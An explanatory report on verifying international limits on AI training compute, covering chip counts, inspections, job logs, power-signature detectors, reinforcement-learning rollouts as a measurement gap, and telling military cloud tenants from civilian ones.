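A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the record accounts for 90% of them, the other 720,000 are enough for $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well over the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. To rule out a hidden run of $10^{24}$ operations, the record has to account for at least 96% of the month. Idle time, repairs and failed jobs could easily take up more than the remaining 4%.

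The verifier also has to know how long the declared work should have taken. If a job could have finished in half its recorded time, the other half is unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues list estimating how long the work should take as an open research problem. Power readings can reduce the uncertainty, though only a little at a busy site, and signed operation counts would reduce it much more.

Weight snapshots would help too, because they don't depend on what the operator chose to record. If an inspector found a hash that matched no declared run, the operator would have to explain it. But snapshots, like every other form of attestation, cover only the chips on the verifier's list. Shavit proposes building that list by tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, and having inspectors confirm that the owner still has it.

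## What inspectors can establish on site

Inspectors can check a list of chips by visiting the site and counting them. They can also trace cables, look for hidden rooms, read job logs, interview staff, install meters and examine code. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start physical inspections almost immediately, because these need no new technology. The difficulty is political, since every check lets outsiders, perhaps from a rival country, learn something the operator would prefer to keep secret.

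| Check | What it can settle | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether the declared chips are there, and whether others are too | How much computing power the operator has, and of what kind |
| Tracing cables | Which chips can work together on one job | The design of the cluster |
| Looking for hidden rooms | Whether the building has space, power and cooling for undeclared machines | The layout and physical security of the site |
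| Reading job logs | What the operator claims each chip did, and when | Customers, projects and the size of each job |
| Interviewing staff | Whether employees' accounts fit the declaration | Anything employees let slip |
| Installing sealed meters | How much power the chips draw after the inspectors leave, and in what pattern | Possibly details of the models, if the readings are fine enough |
| Reading code | What a program does, provided it is the one the chips run | Model designs and training methods |

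### Chips, cables and hidden rooms

To verify a count, inspectors need to pick chips from the operator's register and ask to see them, which can reveal that some are missing. They also need to look up chips from the racks in the register, since some may be undeclared. Serial numbers are easy to fake, so each chip should be authenticated using its secret attestation key.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s on a register are no longer on site. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But 1,000 H100s can perform $10^{24}$ operations, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty, in about 12 days. An operator could remove them after one annual visit and return them long before the next.

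Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest watching the chips between visits. Everything that enters or leaves the building would pass through a few gates that both sides monitor. For this they cite the START treaty's rules on continuous monitoring. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which show whether someone has tampered with them and which inspectors check on site. A camera can also prove that chips are out of use since, as Scher and Thiergart point out, AI chips stacked on a table can't be computing anything.

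Cables limit the size of a job, because chips can work together only if something connects them. If an agreement restricts operators to pods of 128 chips, inspectors can follow the cables out of each pod and confirm that they lead only to the slow link. Scher and Thiergart also mention a more speculative idea, wiring a cluster so that data can pass through a model's layers in only one direction. Inference would still work, but training would not, because it also has to send gradients back. The cluster would need custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily the operator could get around the restriction. Cabling is weaker evidence than it used to be, because Covenant-72B, a large model, was trained over ordinary internet connections.

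Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the design of data centers, including during construction, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants, so that a room or pipe missing from the plans would stand out. If 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, a hidden room with 1,000 might need only 200, less than a tennis court. The chips would still need more than a megawatt of electricity and as much cooling, so inspectors could follow the power lines and pipes to find them.

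A power meter on the whole site would be less useful for finding hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power draw with what the declared chips should use. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a hidden thousand would add 1%. Ordinary changes in workload could easily change the draw by more than that. The comparison is even harder if the site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other computers.

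Inspectors who search a data center to count chips might also see things that have nothing to do with AI, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Inspectors can search only the sites they know about. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself.

### Logs and people

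Job logs can cover far more of a site's history than inspectors could watch, but the operator writes them. Scher and Thiergart distinguish two versions. A basic log lists the type, model, project and size of each job. It reveals relatively little, but an operator could probably falsify it, for example by recording one large run as many small ones. A detailed log lets inspectors check entries by re-running jobs, but it has to reveal the model weights and training data.

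Inspectors can check even a basic log against meter readings and the company's accounts, and ask whether the work it lists makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computation on weather simulations. The claim might be true, but inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Inspectors can also check the logs by interviewing employees. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom companies listed as contributors to well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret project might need fewer, but it would still need people to give the orders, run the machines and falsify the records, and each of them would have to lie convincingly in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable interviews are. A state could confine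 the project to a small, loyal group, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know about it. To protect the operator, both sides could agree in advance on the questions inspectors may ask.

An employee who wants to report a violation needs more protection than an interview gives. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which employees regularly visit the inspectors, always for the same length of time, so the operator can't tell who reported something. During a visit, an employee could also read what the operator has declared about that employee's work. Representatives of both sides would supervise, but neither could see the screen. The employee could then notice a false entry without the inspectors seeing the declaration or the operator seeing what the employee read. At very large companies, visits could be limited to the staff most likely to know about a violation.

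### Letting inspectors in without giving everything away

Managed access is the arms-control term for arrangements that let inspectors answer an agreed question while the host controls what else they see. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country have for decades escorted inspectors throughout their visits. An escort in a data center could similarly keep inspectors to the agreed route and stop them from attaching a device to a server.

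Both sides need reason to trust a sealed meter, because the operator may suspect a hidden transmitter and the verifier may suspect tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, published design that both sides have examined. The operator could scan the meters, take a few apart, and keep them off the internet. The verifier could put them in enclosures that show tampering and regularly inspect a random sample of the enclosures. The most accurate version would need a meter for every chip, or millions worldwide. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

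An escort does little to protect a secret that inspectors have to examine, such as code. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, the code and weights of advanced AI could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest using a neutral party, or having inspectors live on site with limited contact with their home country. If AI is advancing quickly, what the inspectors learned might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. Baker and colleagues discuss limiting the information human auditors can send out, to as little as a single yes or no. They also consider AI auditors, whose memory the operator could wipe afterward, but it is unclear when these would be reliable enough.

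### Recording what permitted work looks like

Scher and Thiergart have a proposal that would make a short look at the code useful for much longer:

1. The operator runs one of its common permitted jobs, such as serving a particular model to users.
2. An inspector reads the code and confirms that the chips are running it. Meanwhile, instruments record the chips' power draw, network traffic or other activity. This recording is the job's signature.
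3. The inspector gives up access to the code, but the instruments stay.
4. If later readings differ too much from the recorded signatures, the inspector asks to see the code again.

A general classifier has to recognize training in any form, possibly on chips and software that were not among its examples. A signature check is easier, because it only has to recognize a limited set of permitted jobs on the machines where inspectors recorded them. It should also be harder to evade, because hidden training would have to look like one of those jobs, whereas a general classifier might accept anything that doesn't look like training.

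The proposal also protects much of the operator's data. A model's power draw should be about the same whether it answers questions about sports or about cybersecurity. Inspectors could record the signature while the model answers harmless questions, and the operator could later run the model on secret questions without showing them to anyone. So inspectors can't learn from the check what the answers are for.

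In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the method would take less than two years to develop, but they didn't know how stable signatures would be or how finely inspectors would have to define a job. For example, serving the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16 H100s might look different from serving it on 128. They also expected inspectors to have trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running on the chips.

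### Kimpson's test on one chip

Tom Kimpson, the lead author of the earlier studies of facility meters and energy use, tested the idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). He found no earlier test that used sensors outside the chip. The experiment used one H200 and a language model with 168 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the Llama model in Scher and Thiergart's example. A probe around the chip's auxiliary power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second, recording 23.4 hours of data over 62 runs.

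The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The other recordings contained undisguised training, five kinds of disguised training, and programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson cut all the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp.

The detector learned only from declared work. It is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the recorded windows at random values of random features. A window that differs from the rest usually ends up alone after only a few splits. If $h(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate window $x$, and $c$ is the number expected for a typical window, the standard score is

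$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

A typical window scores 0.5, and a more unusual one scores higher. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of text generation and idling. This was 0.629, which corresponds to about two thirds of the typical number of splits.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. This result comes mostly from recordings Kimpson had used during development, so the stricter test was to run the detector continuously on a separate day. The detector scored a new window every second, raised an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold, and ended the alarm after five in a row did not exceed it.

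That day's recordings of inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the median. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, so the result doesn't show how quickly the detector would respond to the other four kinds.

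The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only about 28 minutes and processed no prompts. The detector raised no alarm while the chip was generating text, but that period was so short that the true false alarm rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a busy server would set off the detector.

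A conventional classifier that learned from measurements of the same chip, including examples of training, also caught all 188 episodes. It raised three alarms in the same 28 minutes of text generation and none while the chip was idle. Learning from the operator's own chip seems to matter a great deal, because when Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their recordings, the version prepared for disguises labeled all the permitted prompt processing as training.

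The signature check worked by a narrow margin. The hidden training that came closest to passing had a minimum score of 0.658, slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise to the detector, and the recordings do not include the kind of disguise that earlier classifiers missed most often. The experiment also did not cover jobs that ran on several chips.

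### Why the reference recording decides everything

The detector compares new readings with reference recordings of declared work that inspectors made earlier. If those recordings are wrong, the comparison is worthless, and inspectors have to make them on the operator's chips while the operator controls what runs there. Kimpson compares this to a method of verifying nuclear warheads in which inspectors measure an item against a template, and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

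Someone has to make sure that the operator isn't training while the reference is recorded, as with the calibration of a facility meter. Kimpson could assume this because the reference came from the experiment's own honest runs. At a real site, inspectors would have to be able to tell what the chips are running, which is the problem that Scher and Thiergart left open.

The reference also has to include every declared job. When Kimpson left out prompt processing, the detector flagged every window of it. With only text generation in the reference, an alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a detector is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem. Once Kimpson added prompt processing to the reference, the detector flagged only 1 of 170 prompt-processing windows, so a single detector can learn several jobs.

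A commercial operator runs many more than three jobs. Suppose it serves 50 models, and inspectors record prompt processing and text generation for each. Recording each job for 14 minutes, the length Kimpson used, on three different days would take about 70 hours. Inspectors would need more recordings whenever the operator introduced a job with a new signature. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list of jobs, or whether a reference recording from one H200 would work for the H200 next to it. If every chip needs its own reference, the method may be impractical for a large site.

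Recordings from a single day are not enough. In a side experiment, Kimpson made small references from about four minutes of text generation on one day. On average, they flagged 29% of text-generation windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. These references were much shorter than the main detector's and used a different threshold rule, so a full day's recording might do better. The main reference, which included text generation from several days, flagged only 5 of 850 text-generation windows. Idling was less consistent, with the detector flagging 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the next.

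A tainted reference is more dangerous than an incomplete one because it can fail without warning. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways, such as adding training to it. Some of the resulting detectors missed hidden training but raised no more alarms on declared work than a good detector would. One missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, and an inspector who saw no alarms from it would have had no reason to suspect anything.

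Inspectors can check for this kind of failure by running some training themselves and seeing whether the detector flags it. The good detector flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training, while the one that missed every episode flagged 0.17% of it. However, some spoiled detectors passed this test and still missed disguised training, so the test has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as a hidden run might. Inspectors therefore need examples of training to test the detector, even though it doesn't need to learn from them.

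### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means that the chip did something unlike its declared work, but not necessarily that it was training a model. In Kimpson's recordings, hidden training, undisguised training and programs unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score didn't make training more likely. The unrelated programs kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. A job that computed updates to a model and then discarded them, leaving the model unchanged, also set it off.

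The seriousness of an alarm depends on what the agreement requires. If it only bans training, inspectors still have to find out whether the undeclared work was training. If it requires operators to declare every job, any undeclared job breaks the rules, whatever its purpose. Kimpson favors such a requirement because abnormal behavior is hard to spot without a fixed list of what is normal. But it would make operators declare a great deal of harmless work.

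Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which calls for an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. An operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declared work, such as testing a repaired server. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look at the relevant code. If the job was permitted, they would add its signature to the reference. If not, they would have evidence of a violation that the current readings couldn't provide.

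An operator might refuse to show inspectors the code, perhaps to hide a training run or to protect a legitimate military secret. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a country has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation. That would stop operators from using secrecy to block every investigation, but it might make states more reluctant to sign. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often they may ask for it.

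Inspectors could also face more false alarms than they could investigate. If every chip raised one in 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, a site with 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 an hour. But a verifier enforcing a limit on large training runs doesn't need to react to a few seconds of activity on one chip, so it could instead add up the time that all the chips spend in alarm.

On 10,000 H100s, a run of $10^{24}$ operations takes about 4% of a 30-day month. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on for at most about 0.1% of the chip's idle time. If busy chips behaved similarly, a hidden run of that size would stand out clearly, even if the operator split it into short episodes. The only evidence on busy chips so far is those 28 minutes of text generation, which is too little to tell whether they do.

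## Work that is both training and inference

A signature check that accepts text generation as permitted work will probably also accept text generation used to train a model, because the chips do the same thing in both cases. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, trains a model on its own graded answers, and generating those answers can take most of the time in a run.

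### How a model learns from its own answers

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop that goes roughly like this:

1. The current model receives a batch of tasks, such as math problems, and writes several answers to each. Researchers call these answers rollouts.
2. A grader scores every rollout. It can be a program that checks the result, another model, or a person.
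3. The trainer uses the scores to compute a gradient and updates the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones.
4. The new weights go to the machines that generate answers, and the loop begins again.

Each update can require many rollouts. The largest workload in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a study by Nvidia researchers, had 128 tasks with 16 answers each, or 2,048 rollouts per update.

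A common version of the method compares each answer with the others for the same task. If rollout $i$ scores $r_i$, and the scores for its task have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its influence on the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right one gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, they all get 0. The model then learns nothing from them, although they took as much computation to generate as any others.

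Generating rollouts is physically inference, but its purpose is training. It changes no weights and uses the same software that companies use to serve finished models. Gholipour and colleagues point out that, unlike in ordinary serving, a few slow answers can delay the next update, and the system has to record the probability the model assigned to each token.

### The share of a run spent on rollouts

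The share of time spent on rollouts depends mainly on how long the answers are. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of each training step, or 58% with longer reasoning, and cite other measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion parameters. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a math model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for 16,000 tokens and predicts that the share will grow as models take on tasks with many steps.

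The share of time spent on generation can also change a lot within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. In the first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the second stage, which had longer answers, it took 81% and 87%. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as the project's other training stages combined, not counting the original training of the models it started from.

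Operators can have generation and updates take turns on the same GPUs or give each its own pool of GPUs. Sharma and colleagues tested both. Separate pools can also work at the same time if the trainer accepts answers from a slightly older version of the model. In the tests with separate pools, generation had 20% to 33% of the GPUs. That seems low compared with the time shares, but these tests limited answers to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and longer answers would probably require a larger generation pool.

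### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

To produce synthetic data, a finished model writes or rewrites text, and a developer later trains another model on it. The two steps can take place months apart and on different machines. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data. The final training runs took about 1.49 million. The hours aren't directly comparable, because Frontier has a different kind of chip, but the estimated carbon emissions were similar, at 675 tonnes for generating the data and 647 for the final runs.

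In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The teacher's work is ordinary inference, and the student's developer may be a customer of the company that runs the teacher.

Developers also evaluate models during training by having the current version answer test questions. They may use the results to choose which version to keep, but not to update the model. A rule that counts only computation used to update the model would exclude evaluation.

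### What a perfect classifier would report

Suppose 1,000 H100s spend 30 days on reinforcement learning, alternating between generation and updates on the same chips. If generation takes 85% of the time, which is within the measured range, a classifier that always correctly identifies what a chip is doing will label 612,000 of the 720,000 chip-hours as inference. That figure would be 360,000 if generation took 50% of the time, and 684,000 if it took 95%.

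At a single site, the remaining 108,000 hours would still show that the operator was training. But if the operator generated the rollouts at a separate site, the classifier would correctly label all the work there as inference.

The picture changes if the verifier counts operations instead of hours. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model has $W_g$ weights, the model in training has $W_t$, and a share $u$ of the generated tokens goes into one update each, then generation accounts for this share of the operations:

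$$\frac{2W_g}{2W_g + 6uW_t}$$

The formula leaves out grading and the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

| Case | Generation's share of operations |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that uses every token | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning that uses one token in ten | 77% |
| Distillation from a teacher ten times the student's size, using half its text | 87% |

In the simplest case, generating rollouts takes 85% of the time but only 25% of the operations, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory or for the slowest answers. A verifier who ignored rollouts would miss most of the chip-hours and a quarter of the operations. For distillation and heavily filtered data, the verifier would miss most of the operations too.

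### Whether the detectors have seen reinforcement learning

None of the published detectors lists reinforcement learning among the work it was tested on.

| Detector | Undisguised training in the tests | Inference in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated synchronous training and fine-tuning | Simulated text service |
| Telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | 446 runs: supervised training, training on several GPUs, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 352 runs: 264 of language models, 49 of image classifiers, 39 of other models |
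| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that combines several batches per update | Prompt processing |
| Signature check (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | Prompt processing and text generation |

The signature study counts a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update. By that definition, a detector that labeled a window of rollouts as not training would be correct. The definition suits a test of whether an instrument can detect weight changes, but it wouldn't suit a treaty that limits the total computation used to produce a model.

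The facility detector might also miss updates that run on the same chips as generation. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical step for the smaller model took 462 seconds, 373 of them spent on generation, so one of the detector's five-minute readings could fall entirely within that phase. Readings that included the updates might show the one-second training cycle, but no one has tested this.

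Reinforcement learning may produce its own, slower cycle in power use. *EfficientRollout* reports a test in which 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Most of the chips would have been nearly idle during that wait. A busy chatbot service would fill the gap with new requests, so repeated long drops in power might help identify rollouts. The drops would be weaker or absent when generation and updates overlap.

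### Counting everything that feeds an update

An agreement that limits the amount of training has to define what counts as training. A narrow definition would include only the forward and backward passes and the weight updates. A broader one would add the computation used to generate and grade the outputs for those updates, including outputs the developer discarded. Leaving out discarded outputs would exclude much of the computation used to produce a heavily filtered dataset.

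Whether rollouts count as training can determine whether a run is legal. The 2025 draft treaty would cap further training of existing models at $10^{23}$ operations. Suppose the updates in a reinforcement learning run take $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the run trains on every generated token once, counting rollouts brings the total to about $1.07 \times 10^{23}$, just over the limit. If it trains on only one token in ten, the total is about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$.

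To apply the broader definition, a verifier would need trustworthy operation counts from every chip that generated or graded data, and records linking those outputs to the training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes signed measurements of the computation in a training run. It also suggests classifying work by stage and separating improvements made after the main training run from deployment. But the counters on a chip that generates text don't record whether the text is sent to a customer or used for training.

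The agreement would also need rules for shared data. If five models learn from one synthetic dataset, the rules could count all the compute used to generate it toward each model's total, or divide that compute among the models. Counting all of it for each model would be safer for a rule about how capable a model can become, because each model benefits from the whole dataset. Dividing it would let a developer lower each model's total by training more models.

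### Following the weights

When generation and updates take place at different sites, the generation site sends rollouts to the update site and receives new weights back. The weights are much easier to notice because they are far larger. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they take up 60 GB at 2 bytes each. A batch of 2,048 rollouts with 4,096 tokens each takes up about 67 MB, even with 4 bytes for each token and another 4 for its probability.

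The generation site also needs new weights often. In the overlapping runs that Sharma and colleagues tested, the trainer used answers generated with weights that were at most one or two versions old. The larger model in *CantoneseLLM v2* took about 15 minutes per step, so sending its full weights after every step would require an average of about 540 Mb/s. Under the 1 Mb/s limit that Scher and Thiergart propose, one transfer would take more than five days, and chips behind the limit would generate text with increasingly outdated weights. Compression could make the transfers smaller, as it did for Covenant-72B.

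A verifier could also check the weights on the generating chips. Shavit proposes hashed snapshots of the weights, and the hash would change after every update. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. An operator generating rollouts would then have to declare the training run that keeps changing the model. To enforce this, the verifier would need trustworthy snapshots and a register of declared models.

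This wouldn't work for synthetic data or distillation from a finished model, because no new weights come back. Only text leaves the site, and it may look just like answers to customers.

### Declaring what outputs are for

An agreement could require operators to declare which model ran each large generation job, who received the output, and whether any of it would be used for training. Job logs that show many answers to the same prompt, stored with the probability of every token, would suggest reinforcement learning, although evaluations can also repeat prompts.

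Rerunning part of a job can confirm that the declared model produced the recorded output, but it can't show what the operator did with the output afterwards. An operator could also honestly declare that a model was answering customers and then train on the stored conversations a year later.

It would therefore be more useful to put the main duty on whoever trains the model. The record of a training run already has to include its data if a verifier is going to rerun samples. Rules could also require the developer to state where each part of the data came from and, if a model generated it, how much computation that took. Inspectors could compare these statements with the logs of the site that generated the data. They would need access to both sites, and they could easily lose track of text that the developer had edited or bought from someone else.

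### Rules that permit inference

A verifier can check a ban on all training without classifying rollouts as training or inference. It only has to find the chips that update model weights, because reinforcement learning and distillation both require such updates. However, the operator could do most of the generation openly at permitted inference sites, so the hidden site could be much smaller than one that handled the whole run.

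A rule that restricts certain sites to inference could also require them to run only registered models with fixed weights. That would prohibit rollouts for reinforcement learning, and weight snapshots could provide evidence of a violation. But operators would have to register every new version of a model, and the sites could still produce synthetic data.

Limits on the size of training runs are harder to adapt. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart focused on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and said that later agreements might also have to cover inference or further training. If reinforcement learning keeps growing, a limit on pre-training alone will miss a growing share of the computation that goes into a model. A broader limit would cover it only if the verifier had reliable records from both the sites that generate the data and the sites that train on it.

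## Telling military tenants from civilian ones

Even with complete records of what a site trained and generated, a verifier could not tell whom the work was for, because military and civilian tenants can run the same model on identical chips. The verifier needs evidence from documents and people, and much of it concerns a company or tenant rather than a particular job.

### Why instruments can't identify the customer

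When a chip runs a language model, its power draw depends mainly on the model's design, the length of the prompts and answers, and the number of requests it handles at once. None of these depends on who is asking. The subject of a request changes the values the chip processes, but the large effect of input values in the A100 tests came from extremes such as all zeros. Ordinary text produces a varied mix of values, so military and civilian requests of similar length should take about the same energy.

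Some armed forces use models that civilians can't get. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) mentions custom models that his AI company, Anthropic, provides to national security customers. If a developer makes such a model by training a commercial one further, the weights change but the operations for each token stay the same. A model with a new design might have a recognizable power signature, but inspectors would first need a reference recording from a machine running it, which an army is unlikely to allow.

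The timing of the work might differ even if the work itself doesn't. For any pattern $x$ in the measurements, the odds that a tenant is military change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{military}\mid x)}{P(\text{civilian}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{military})}{P(x\mid\text{civilian})}\times\frac{P(\text{military})}{P(\text{civilian})}$$

A pattern of activity helps distinguish military tenants from civilian ones only if one kind is more likely to produce it. Suppose 1 tenant in 50 is military, and military tenants are twice as likely as civilian ones to be busy at night. Seeing a tenant busy at night then raises the probability that it is military from 2% to about 4%. A load that rose shortly before each of a dozen air raids would be much stronger evidence, but the observer would have to separate that tenant's load from everyone else's, and news sites and chatbots also get busy when a war starts.

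### Evidence about sites, tenants and jobs

| Evidence | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A site, if the armed forces own it | A commercial owner can rent to anyone |
| Contracts | A tenant, and sometimes the general kind of work | They often don't name a site |
| Security accreditation | A service or site that may hold military data | It doesn't show that any is there |
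| Separate buildings or networks | A site, or part of one | A separate network inside a shared building is hard to see from outside |
| Staff with security clearances | A site or a tenant | Civilian agencies need cleared staff too |
| Customer identity checks | A tenant | The tenant may be acting for someone else |
| Billing records | A tenant, and which services it used, where and how much | They don't show what the work was for |
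| Intelligence | A site, a tenant or a job | Outsiders can rarely check it |

Defense contracts are often public, but a contract with a cloud company is weak evidence about any one of the company's sites. Suppose the company has 200 data centers, and ten of them do military work. Someone who knows only about the contract and picks one of the company's sites at random will pick a purely civilian one 95% of the time.

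Combining several kinds of evidence can better distinguish military tenants from civilian ones. A contract may identify the tenant, a billing record may connect that tenant to a location, and an employee may know what the job is. The operator could have access to all three, but an outside verifier usually has only the contract unless the operator cooperates or an intelligence agency obtains the rest.

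### How the Pentagon uses commercial clouds

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud computing to the US Defense Department under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract. This work can run in the same data halls as civilian work or in isolated ones, depending mostly on how sensitive the data is.

The US Department of Defense grades cloud services by impact level. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that needs protection, and level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. At levels 2 and 4, military users can share machines with ordinary customers as long as software keeps their data apart. Level 5 normally requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, and level 6 requires an environment reserved for classified work. Accreditation at one of these levels permits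 a service to handle the data but does not show that it is doing so.

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, which are groups of data centers that customers select as a single location. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves two regions, US DoD Central and US DoD East, for the Defense Department and serves them from Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia. Oracle has Pentagon-specific facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon offers similar regions but doesn't publish their locations.

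An outsider can recognize these reserved regions because the companies advertise them, but a region's name gives at best a city. Even with the address, the outsider would know only who the tenant is, not whether the region processes intelligence or the department's travel expenses.

Google's arrangements are harder to recognize. According to The Intercept, Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and smaller air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet. Some of the Pentagon's Top Secret work can run inside Google's own data centers. From the street, a hall with an air-gapped network in one corner probably looks like any other hall. Google also sells small modular data centers for use near bases or battlefields. A container of servers on an army base is probably the easiest military data center to identify, because of its location.

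A data center's location outside the United States is some evidence against American military use. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that contractors must store the Defense Department's data within the country, unless it is on the department's own premises or an authorized official permits an exception. But an army may want its computing close to the fighting because a shorter connection allows faster responses. According to the article, the military is therefore more likely to use a commercial site in the Gulf to run AI models than to store data.

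### Intermediaries and shared sites

The tenant billed for the chips is often not the final user. A military analyst might use a defense contractor's program that sends requests to an AI developer, which rents its chips from a cloud company. The cloud company's records list the developer as the customer, and the developer's records list the contractor, so the analyst may not appear in either.

Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. The records would link computing use to real people and organizations and help investigators after an incident. But the proposal covers only firms that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, not services that offer access to a ready-made model. A military user at the end of a chain like this one would be using such a service.

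American rules on customer identity had a narrower aim. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report foreign training runs of highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump rescinded the order a year later. An order from 2021 had already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so the plan didn't depend on Executive Order 14110 alone.

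The proposed rules would do little to help find military tenants, even if providers followed them perfectly. They didn't cover domestic customers, so they didn't apply to the US military's own use of American clouds. Providers would have reported to the US government, and a foreign verifier would have had no right to see the records. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks to include domestic customers with very large computing needs, but a military user can do a great deal with an ordinary amount of computation.

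A single contract can also cover both military and civilian users. Under Project Nimbus, Amazon and Google provide cloud computing to Israel's civilian agencies, its Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies. Someone who learned that a site served Nimbus would know that the Israeli government used it, but not which part of the government.

Cloud companies often keep copies of data in several buildings, so that one fire doesn't destroy it, and this spreads military work more widely. Imagine a region with three sites of 10,000 servers each, and a military tenant whose ten servers are assigned independently and at random. The chance that all three sites have at least one of them is

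$$1 - 3\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.95$$

although the tenant uses only 0.03% of the region's servers. Real companies don't place work at random, but the example shows why asking whether a site has any military tenant may be of little use. At many sites the answer could be yes, and an observer would learn more from the military share of the work and from what that share does.

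### Microsoft's review of a military customer

A cloud provider can learn what its tenants do much more easily than an outsider can, but Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows that even a provider may miss a lot.

In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had used Microsoft's Azure cloud service or AI products to harm people, or had broken the terms of service.

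Microsoft said in the same statement that it couldn't see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provide, or see how customers use its software on their own servers. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing.

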